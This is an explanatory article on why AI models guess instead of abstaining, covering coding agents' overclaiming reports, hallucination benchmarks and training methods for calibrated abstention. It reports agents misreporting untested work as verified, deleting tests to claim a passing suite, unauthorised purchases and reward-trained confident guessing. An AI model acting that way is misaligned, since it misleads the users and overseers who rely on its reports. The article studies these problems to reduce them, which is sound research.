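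The code is the same in both cases and may well be correct. But the bad report says "all invoice totals" when the agent checked only three invoices, and "ready to merge" implies that the tests passed. A developer who reads it will probably merge the change, and may learn of a fault in refunds only when a customer reports it. Yang and colleagues found 56 claims in which an agent treated a limited check as proof that everything worked. In one, a plugin passed a 19-millisecond test that used a stand-in for the real program. The agent said the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it.

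An agent should state in the first sentence of its report that the work is untested, because the developer may read no further. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, describes an agent that first reported that it had implemented both requested functions, and only afterwards mentioned that its own tests had failed because a package was missing. The study counted this as an overclaim. The report would have been much less misleading if the agent had mentioned the failed tests first.

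Before writing the report, the agent could try to start the database if it has permission. It should not guess the database password, or delete the tests that need the database and then report that the suite passes. Running the tests against a simple stand-in for the database is a useful partial check, and the report should describe it as partial.

### The cost of constant questions

People use agents so that they don't have to supervise every step. If a developer starts a job in the evening and the agent soon stops to ask a question, no work gets done until the developer answers the next morning. People who are often asked for approval may also start clicking "yes" without reading, and the requests would then no longer protect them.

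But an agent can be honest about untested work without interrupting anyone. The good report on the invoices contains no questions and takes less than a minute to read. A false report can take longer to sort out. In the cases Yang and colleagues followed, users needed a median of three messages, and an average of more than four, to deal with a claim after they first challenged it. These figures leave out the harm from claims that nobody challenged.

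Agents can also limit their questions to actions with serious consequences. OpenAI tested models on office tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions, with and without a policy on when to get the user's approval, such as before some purchases. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended outcomes in 8.0% of runs, down from 18.8%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate of unintended outcomes fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, so a more careful model has less to gain from such a policy. These rates don't measure the time users spent answering questions.

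An agent can look through the whole task at the start and ask all its questions while the user is still at the desk. If a question comes up later, it can work on the parts that don't depend on the answer. For example, if it finds at two in the morning that it needs to delete old records, it can finish everything else and leave the deletion for the user to approve. This delays that step by a few hours, which is worth it if rebuilding the records would take 50.

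## How often do current models answer anyway, and why?

A model answering a factual question from memory has no log to check, unlike an agent that needs to find out which tests it ran. Whether the model declines when it doesn't know seems to depend largely on how its developer trained it. Any explanation of why models guess has to account for large differences between leading models. On a hard test in late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 22 wrong answers per hundred questions, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave between two and four but also got fewer questions right.

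### Wrong answers per hundred questions

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that penalises a wrong guess but not an abstention. The test covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs it, released version 1.1 in October 2026, which drops questions that had become too easy, adds new ones and rewords ambiguous ones.

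The test's *hallucination rate* is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. This differs from the share of all questions answered wrongly and from the share of given answers that are wrong. A separate *net score* subtracts wrong answers from right ones, per hundred questions.

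Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 68% of the questions right and a net score (right minus wrong) of 46. It therefore got about 22% wrong and left only 10% unanswered or partly answered. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, is 22/32, or 69%.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, giving wrong answers to 4% of the questions it didn't get right. That means about two to four wrong answers per hundred questions. The upper limit assumes it got nothing right. The lower limit comes from its net score, which was outside the top three and so at most 46. Argon therefore got no more than about 48% right, leaving at least 52 questions per hundred wrong or unanswered, and 4% of 52 is about two.

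Newer models from OpenAI still guess often. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra, so Astra probably at least matched the 66% accuracy that Claude Opus 5.5 had already reached. It would then have answered at most about 20 questions in every hundred incorrectly. Fable 5.2's top accuracy doesn't show how often it guesses, because the most accurate model can have a high or low hallucination rate.

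The table covers four models whose published figures allow a full breakdown. The two rows for the earlier questions come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and are not directly comparable with the v1.1 rows. The last column applies the penalty of 4 from the nurse's example. Small differences are due to rounding.

| Model and question set | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score at λ = 4 |
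|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 | −20 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 58.5 | 4.5 | 37 | 11% | 54 | 40.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, earlier set | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% | 43 | −13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, earlier set | 50 | 7.5 | 42.5 | 15% | 42 | 20 |

GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon have almost the same net score, but GPT-6 Astra gives 13 more right answers per hundred questions and 11.5 more wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only if an error is less than about 1.1 times as bad as a right answer is good. At a penalty of 4 per error, both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would score lower than a system that declined every question. These questions are deliberately hard, though, and a hospital's everyday questions would produce fewer errors.

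A model that knows little can also have a low hallucination rate if it declines most questions. On the earlier questions, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably knew few of the answers and declined nearly everything else. The rate can also rise when a model improves. If a model gets 60 questions right and ten wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it declined, its rate doubles to 10/20, or 50%, although it makes no more mistakes. This effect explains some of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Argon, so the number of wrong answers per hundred questions is a better guide for users.

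When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched this test in November 2025, the best net scores were slightly above zero, so even the leading models were wrong almost as often as right. By autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 44 at one of its settings. Much of that gain must have come from knowing more, since at its highest setting it still gave a wrong answer, instead of declining, on half of the questions it didn't get right.

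### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that models guess because the tests on which developers compete reward guessing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One replies "I don't know" to the other 40, while the other guesses and gets a tenth of them right. If a right answer earns a point and everything else earns nothing, the guessing model wins 64 to 60 despite making 36 mistakes. If each mistake lost a point, the guessing model would score 28 and the cautious model would still score 60.

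Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users' requests on a scale, but under its grading instructions an admission of ignorance could still score lower than a reply that contains invented facts.

OpenAI illustrated the effect with two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many mistakes.

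Google faced a similar trade-off with Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis reported that, on the earlier version of AA-Omniscience, Argon was 5 percentage points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released more than seven months earlier. The new model would have looked like a step backwards on accuracy alone, but the test also penalised errors, so Argon's much greater willingness to decline counted in its favour.

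The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that guessing raises scores on such tests, not how far test scores influenced the training of any particular model. The large companies all compete on much the same benchmarks, yet their models differ widely, so developers can evidently resist any pressure from benchmarks to build models that guess. Their rankings also change quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the strong results of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. A year later, an Anthropic model led on accuracy and guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer, while Google's models had the lowest error rates among the leaders.

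Some of the scoring has changed as well. In the overall index that Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026, accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination has a weight of 5%. Take a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and declines the rest. One more right answer raises its accuracy by 1 percentage point, which adds 0.1 points to the index. One wrong answer raises its hallucination rate from 0 to 1/40, or 2.5%, which subtracts 0.125 points. A further guess is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above

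0.125 / (0.1 + 0.125) = 56%

That is an improvement on the 0% of an accuracy-only test, but it is still well below the 80% that the nurse's chatbot needs.

### Ratings that favour confidence

Nahar and colleagues found that users are less satisfied with "I don't know" than with a false answer, and training can make a model reflect that preference. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose the reply that sounds more certain, the chatbot learns to sound certain.

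*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) found that the human comparisons developers use in post-training were biased against text that expresses uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang et al., 2024) found that reward models tended to favour replies with a high stated confidence, whatever the quality of the answer. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, but less closely after post-training.

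The GPT-4 comparison is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because post-training includes more than human ratings. Guessing starts before any ratings, since a freshly pre-trained model already invents birthdays. Post-training therefore has to teach the model to decline, and a preference for confident answers makes this harder to learn.

### Rewards for checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards removes the human rater but can create the same problem. An automatic checker usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard question. One is a lucky right answer, five are wrong and two say "I don't know". The average reward is 1/8.

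If a model attempts a problem eight times, it might give one right answer, five wrong answers and two admissions that it doesn't know. When the right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the average reward is 1/8. A common training method compares each attempt's reward with that average. The right answer is 7/8 above it, so training makes that answer more likely. The other seven attempts are each 1/8 below it, so training discourages an admission of ignorance as much as a wrong answer. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. This reward therefore never makes abstaining more likely, and it makes abstaining less likely whenever a guess succeeds.

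AbstentionBench provides some evidence that models answer questions when they should abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing questions that a model should not simply answer, including mathematics and science problems with necessary information removed. Fine-tuning models for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects in which developers most often train reasoning models. Using a larger model made little difference.

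That result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, however. The open reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues compared with ordinary versions, such as a Llama model fine-tuned by DeepSeek, had learned by imitating a stronger reasoning model's solutions, and could have copied its habit of always finishing with an answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), Song, Shi and Zhao tested the training method directly and found that ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning could reduce a model's refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%.

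In 2025, OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 was more accurate than the earlier o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, but hallucinated more often, at a rate of 33% compared with 16%. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 made more claims overall, which led to more correct claims and more incorrect ones.

Reasoning doesn't have to make a model guess. Gemini 4 Argon had its 4% hallucination rate at its highest reasoning setting. Models seem to guess because of rewards that treat abstaining as a failure, and developers can change those rewards, as the next section explains.

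### When a familiar name switches off "can't answer"

Rewards may explain why a model learns to guess. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) examines what happens inside one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, when it guesses. The paper breaks down the model's internal activity into *features*, patterns that tend to respond to one recognisable idea, and traces how some features strengthen or suppress others.

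Researchers found that Haiku has a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. If the question names something familiar, other features suppress this group and the model answers. Haiku answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but said it did not know when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, Haiku said that Batkin played chess.

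This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the features changed the answer. It also suggests how an ordinary hallucination can happen. The features respond to familiar names, and a name can be familiar even when the model has not learned the fact the user wants. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. When they asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who has written papers, it declined to answer.

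The chatbot could get the nurse's question wrong in the same way. A drug's name may appear thousands of times in a model's training text, while the dose for patients with weak kidneys appears only a few times. If the familiar name is enough to suppress "can't answer", the chatbot will give a dose whether or not it has learned the right one.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Google's small Gemma 2 models. They identified directions in the models' internal activity that distinguish familiar people, films and other subjects from unfamiliar ones. Changing the activity along these directions could make a model decline a question about a famous subject or invent facts about an unknown one. The directions came from the pre-trained model but also controlled refusals in the version trained for chat, so chat training had apparently reused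 an existing way of recognizing familiar subjects.

This mechanism is compatible with the explanations based on scoring and rewards, because training can affect how easily familiarity suppresses the default. It might help explain why a model as knowledgeable as Fable 5.1 guesses so often, since a model that recognises nearly every subject would seldom leave the "can't answer" default on. But that is a guess based on much smaller or older models. The mechanism also does little to explain errors in long calculations, where the model may recognise everything in the question and still make a mistake halfway through.

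### Whether instructions help

If guessing comes from training, a user may not be able to stop it by explaining the consequences of an error. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 models school mathematics problems, medical exam questions and graduate-level science questions, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. The models rarely abstained, even when the stated penalty was 100.

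If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 100, and declining to answer scores 0, a model should answer only when it is more than 99% likely to be right. A model that answers every question and is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 points per question, when it could score 0 by never answering. Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that a prompt can't override training that rewards any answer over none.

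*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) gives more encouraging results. It tested models on multiple-choice medical questions, some of them altered to make them harder to answer. Many accurate models failed to abstain when uncertain. But adding an explicit option to abstain consistently led to safer abstention, and helped far more than altering the questions did. Larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement.

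*I-CALM* (2026) tested a prompt that asks a model for its confidence, states the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and adds a few principles about truthfulness and humility. Its main experiment used GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. The model answered fewer questions, abstaining more often on those it was likely to get wrong, so a smaller share of its answers were false. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the prompt made it better at choosing which questions to answer without improving its knowledge.

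The form of the instruction explains part of the disagreement. Following a stated penalty requires a model to estimate its chance of being right, work out the threshold and compare the two, while using an explicit option only requires it to judge "I don't know" more suitable than the other choices. In Moon's experiment with small open models, permission to reply "I abstain" had a far larger effect than the required confidence. Models may therefore respond mostly to the permission to decline and only slightly to the number.

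Permission to abstain can also make a model abstain too often, as GPT-4o did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. Abstaining more is an improvement only if the model mainly withholds wrong answers, as GPT-5 mini did in the *I-CALM* experiment.

How often a model answers anyway also depends on the task. Good models get nearly all school mathematics problems right, so they gain little by declining unless the penalty for a wrong answer is severe. Developers also train models heavily on problems like these, with rewards that give no credit for abstaining. Many PopQA questions, by contrast, are about obscure people and works. If the features found in Claude and Gemma also exist in GPT-5 mini, an unfamiliar name would already make it more likely to decline, and a prompt would only need to strengthen that tendency.

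Differences between models probably account for more of it. GPT-5 mini belongs to the same family as the model that declined 52% of SimpleQA questions, whereas o4-mini, released a few months earlier, declined 1%. A prompt that works on a model already inclined to abstain may have no effect on one that almost never abstains. Later models are also more responsive than the 11 in the penalty experiment seem to have been. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested in late 2025 did at least abstain more as the stated threshold rose.

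Prompts can therefore override training to some extent. Kirichenko and colleagues, whose results for reasoning models were discouraging, still found that a carefully written system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) increased abstention. But none of these experiments shows that a prompt can make a model abstain on the right questions at the right threshold, and few of them used the models that a hospital would buy at the end of 2026.

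For the nurse's chatbot, the evidence favours listing "I cannot confirm this dose" as a permitted reply rather than warning sternly about the harm from errors. The hospital should then test the prompt on dosing questions with known answers, counting the wrong doses it prevents and the right ones it withholds. It should repeat the test whenever it changes models, because a prompt tuned for a model that guesses as often as Fable 5.1 could make a model like Argon decline far too often.

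## Can a model be trained to know when to hold back?

A prompt can make a model abstain more often, but it doesn't change the tendencies the model learned from rewards that gave no credit for "I don't know". Since 2023, researchers have tried several alternative rewards, and most reduce wrong answers. They usually reduce right answers too, so methods are best compared by how many right answers they lose for each error they prevent.

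### Examples that end in "I don't know"

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate correct answers to questions. If the model doesn't know an answer, the example teaches it to state a fact it can't recall, which is close to teaching it to invent one. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and Lin, 2023) proposed changing the training examples to fit what the model knows.

*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes the method's two stages. The developer first asks the model the training questions and finds those it gets wrong, then replaces the answers to those questions with a refusal such as "I don't know", leaves the other answers unchanged, and trains the model on the whole set. Zhang and colleagues reported that the model became better both at answering questions within its knowledge and at declining the rest. They called refusal a "meta-skill" because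 it carried over to other tasks.

Later tests were less encouraging. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a version of R-Tuning to train a model on general factual questions, then tested it on school mathematics problems. The model abstained on 91.3% of them and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before the training. In *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B's score on multiple-choice science questions fell from 81.7% to 10.3% after R-Tuning. Both papers used R-Tuning as a baseline for their own methods, so the researchers had little reason to tune it carefully. In *TIAR*, R-Tuning worked well with Qwen3-8B and poorly with Llama, so the outcome seems to depend a good deal on the model.

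The labels are also crude. Wei and colleagues asked the model each question 256 times and marked it unknown only if every answer was wrong. A question the model got right just once therefore counted as known, and training taught the model to answer it. The labels stay fixed while the model changes, so they can be out of date before training ends.

### A reward with three values

Reinforcement learning can avoid fixed labels because the model learns from its current attempts. *TruthRL* gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The training method then compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question.

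In the earlier example of eight attempts at a hard question, with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average reward is now −0.5. An abstention is 0.5 above that average, so training makes abstaining more likely. On an easier question with five right answers, one wrong one and two abstentions, the average is 0.5, so training makes abstaining less likely. The reward therefore encourages abstaining only when wrong attempts outnumber right ones.

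Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on factual questions with retrieved documents. They also varied the reward for abstaining, which changes the confidence threshold that the reward implies. The table gives results per hundred questions, and the last two columns apply penalties of 1 and 4 for each wrong answer:

| Training | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 |
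|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 | 5.3 | −125.2 |
| Abstaining treated as an error | 0% | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 20.8 | −97.7 |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 | 30.8 | −49.9 |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 37.2 | −21.0 |
| Abstaining earns 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 | 34.7 | −12.7 |

Training with the standard three-way reward more than halved the model's wrong answers and increased its right ones. Compared with a reward that treats abstention as an error, it produced 3.7 fewer right answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones, which is worthwhile unless errors do very little harm. The extra abstentions were also largely appropriate. On a subset of questions that almost no method could answer, the model abstained 84.5% of the time, while models trained only for accuracy answered nearly all of them wrongly.

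At the nurse's penalty of 4, though, every model in the table scores worse than a system that never answers. The training improved the model's choices but did not make it reliable enough for that job.

### Raising the penalty

A fixed penalty of 1 suits only some uses. Mohamadi and colleagues found that models largely ignore penalties stated in a prompt, and then proposed a method called Reinforced Hesitation. It uses the earlier scoring, with its penalty λ for a wrong answer, as the training reward. The developer trains a separate model for each value of λ.

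The first tests used logic puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. When trained with no penalty, Qwen3-1.7B answered every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. Models trained with penalties of 1, 2 or 5 got fewer than 2% wrong. They abstained on 5 to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60 to 95% of the hard ones, so they had learned something about which puzzles they could solve.

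About 80 steps into training, the model trained with a penalty of 10 was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 that figure was back to 10%, while the model still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. It had evidently kept its ability to solve puzzles throughout, so a developer who stopped the run at step 80 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what it could do.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3.5-4B showed a similar but less sharp trade-off. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, while abstention rose from almost nothing to 34.39%. The scores below follow from the published rates, per hundred problems:

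| Training penalty | Right | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 | Score at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | 77.2 | 43.0 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.25 | 81.4 | 62.6 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.75 | 60.1 | 51.9 | 35.4 |

A training penalty of 1 is worthwhile, because it removes five wrong answers for one right answer lost. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 removes another 3.5 wrong answers but loses almost 25 right ones. The model trained at 1 is therefore better than the model trained at 10 for someone whose real penalty is 4. These figures probably slightly overstate the models' performance, since the researchers used the same validation problems to choose which version of each model to keep.

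### Asking again after an abstention

A larger system can also use an abstention to decide where to send the question next. Mohamadi and colleagues built a cascade from their own models, which are the same size but were trained with different penalties. It starts with the most cautious model and moves to a less cautious one each time it gets "I don't know". The cascades described earlier instead save money by starting with a small model.

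On MATH, the full cascade got 89.97% of the problems right with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. A majority vote over 16 answers from the unpenalised model got 91.05% right but used about ten times as many queries.

Without the unpenalised model as its last step, the cascade answers 88.54% of problems correctly and 6.86% incorrectly. Adding that model produces 1.4 more right answers and 3.1 more wrong ones per hundred problems, so fewer than a third of the answers it adds are right. A system that can pass the remaining problems to a person should do that instead of running the last step.

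The researchers also asked the same model again when it abstained, which can help because its output varies randomly between attempts. On the logic puzzles, allowing up to 64 attempts raised the share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%. About 79% of the extra answers were therefore right. That is a good result if errors and right answers matter equally, but it falls just short at a penalty of 4, where an answer has to be right 80% of the time to be worth giving. Asking again until the model answers can therefore undo part of the caution it learned from the penalty.

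### Rewarding an honest probability

Training a separate model for every penalty is expensive, and a hospital may not know its penalty in advance. A model that states an accurate probability leaves the threshold to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained one with a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

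reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, the measure used earlier to compare models' confidence.

Suppose the nurse's chatbot has a dose with a 70% chance of being right. It could state any confidence it liked:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
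| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Stating 90% instead of 70% gains 0.08 when the dose is right and loses 0.32 when it is wrong. Since the dose is right only 70% of the time, the exaggeration loses on average, and so does false modesty. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

which is highest when q equals p. An honest model then earns p² on average, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

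Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the model earned only the Brier part, it could give a dose it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, while an answer given honestly at 70% confidence would lose 0.21 on average. The choice of confidence term matters too. Suppose the developer replaced the Brier score with another standard measure, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate error at 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that their combined reward doesn't have this problem.

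Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of those paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. After ordinary training for right answers, the model had an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37, which is what one would expect if it stated about 100% confidence every time. RLCR cut the error to 0.03 with almost the same accuracy, 62.1%, and raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69.

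Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to write an analysis of its own uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis.

In the one comparison available, training a model to report calibrated confidence didn't beat training it with a direct penalty for wrong answers. Mohamadi and colleagues tested an RLCR-style model, which is trained to report calibrated confidence, on MATH and had it abstain when its confidence fell below a threshold. It matched their penalty-trained model when errors carried no penalty and scored lower when they did. A developer who knows the penalty for errors may do better to train for it, while RLCR is more attractive if that penalty varies between users.

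### Rewards that follow what the model knows

The three-way reward scores every abstention the same, whether the model could not have answered correctly or probably would have. *KARL* and *TIAR* both adjust the reward using the model's other attempts at the same question.

Gao and colleagues want to solve a problem they call the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of attempts contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In those groups an abstention is better than average, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to find the right answers it is capable of finding. In one of their runs, the model soon abstained on everything. All its attempts then earned the same reward, so no attempt was better than average and learning stopped.

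*KARL* gives an abstention a reward of −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any attempt in the group is right, and a reward of 1 if none is. Training has two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use a plain reward for right answers, which gives the model time to learn which questions it can answer. In the second, all questions use this abstention rule, which turns the remaining errors into abstentions.

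The results look good on the paper's own measure of reliability, but the choice of penalty changes the ranking. The test questions here are from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries:

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way reward | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 23.4 | −11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, *KARL* | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.0 | −24.1 |
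| Qwen2.5-7B, three-way reward | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 | 6.8 | −8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, *KARL* | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 | 2.1 | −70.5 |

*KARL* restores right answers that the simpler reward had suppressed, but it also restores wrong ones. It is the better choice for Llama only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. For Qwen, the threshold is about 0.75 times.

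The rule for deciding what the model knows probably explains part of this. *KARL* penalizes the model for abstaining if any of its attempts at the question is right. If a model makes eight attempts with a 20% chance of being right on each, at least one will be right 83% of the time, and the model will be penalized for abstaining on a question it usually gets wrong. That is reasonable when the aim is to strengthen weak knowledge, but a model used on a ward needs a stricter standard.

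*TIAR* adds 1 − 2p̂ to the training signal for each abstention, where p̂ is the share of attempted answers that are right. With one right answer and five wrong ones, this adds about 0.67. With five right and one wrong, it subtracts about 0.67. The researchers first tried adjusting the reward itself, but this raised the group's average reward on hard questions and so weakened the signal for the rare right answers. Making the adjustment after rewards are compared with the average avoids this.

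*TIAR* improved only slightly on the plain three-way reward. It had a better balance of correct and unnecessary abstentions on 17 of 31 test sets, and every result came from a single training run. The three-way reward already favours abstention on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones, so there may have been little room for improvement.

### A separate selector

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second component to judge its answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-14B for both.

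To build the selector, the researchers collected four answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and marked them right or wrong. They trained a small add-on to the model to predict those marks from the question and the answer, then calibrated its scores on 500 other questions. The system shows an answer only if its calibrated score is above the required confidence. They compared the selector with P(True), the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, calibrated on the same 500 questions.

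The results below combine two required confidence levels, 65% and 85%. Under the paper's scoring, described earlier, answering is better than abstaining only when the model's confidence exceeds the required level.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong among answers | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong among answers | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
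| Best reinforcement-learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always abstain | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector let the system answer more questions with fewer errors among the answers, which changing the threshold alone could hardly have done. The selector had learned a better signal than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.852 against 0.779. The extra labels don't fully explain the improvement, because the results hardly changed when the researchers used the same 8,000 marked answers only to rescale P(True).

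Reinforcement learning taught the model to abstain: every variant answered far fewer questions than the model did with the prompt alone, and made fewer errors among the answers it gave. None of the tested changes, such as comparing more attempts at once or tying the reward to the stated threshold, gave a consistent gain across three repetitions. The twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7 hours, and the three selector runs took 1.9 hours.

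These results don't refute *TruthRL*. Terven and colleagues used different data, a different grader and only 504 training questions per run, and they say their results don't rule out success with another training setup. The results do show that a developer with one computer should try a selector first.

On NQ-Open, a different set of factual questions, the selector beat calibrated P(True) but still did worse than always abstaining. Only 57% of the answers it released were right, below even the lower required confidence of 65%. It ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.787, so the problem may be largely that it was calibrated on a different collection. A hospital might fix that by recalibrating the selector on its own questions, though the study didn't test this.

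### Acting on a stated belief

More accurate confidence estimates help only if the model acts on them, and small models still show the mismatch described earlier between stated confidence and action. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, found that six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters contradicted their own stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of decisions when asked for a direct reply.

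One of their cases is a student at risk of dropping out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so a college should step in if the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The researchers first asked each model for the probability without mentioning costs. They then trained it to keep that probability when told the costs and to choose the action that followed from it.

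After training that included the written calculation, the three strongest models went against their own probability estimates in fewer than 2% of decisions presented in a familiar way. The skill carried over well to new subjects, but less well to new ways of describing the costs, such as bets instead of insurance.

Yamin and colleagues also removed one or both costs from some cases, so that no decision was justified. Untrained models asked for a direct reply recognised what was missing in 11 to 43% of cases. Short-answer training raised this to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others. But these trained models made worse decisions on complete cases than a model trained only for those cases. For five of the six models, the best system used one model to check whether both costs were given and another to decide.

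This training uses the model's own probability as its target, so it needs no answer key but also can't correct a bad probability. A chatbot that is 95% sure of a wrong dose would recommend that dose more consistently after training.

### Confessions

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), OpenAI researchers had GPT-5 Thinking write a second message after its reply, reporting whether it had followed its instructions and where it had fallen short. During training, a judge scored this confession only for honesty, and the score did not affect the reward for the original reply.

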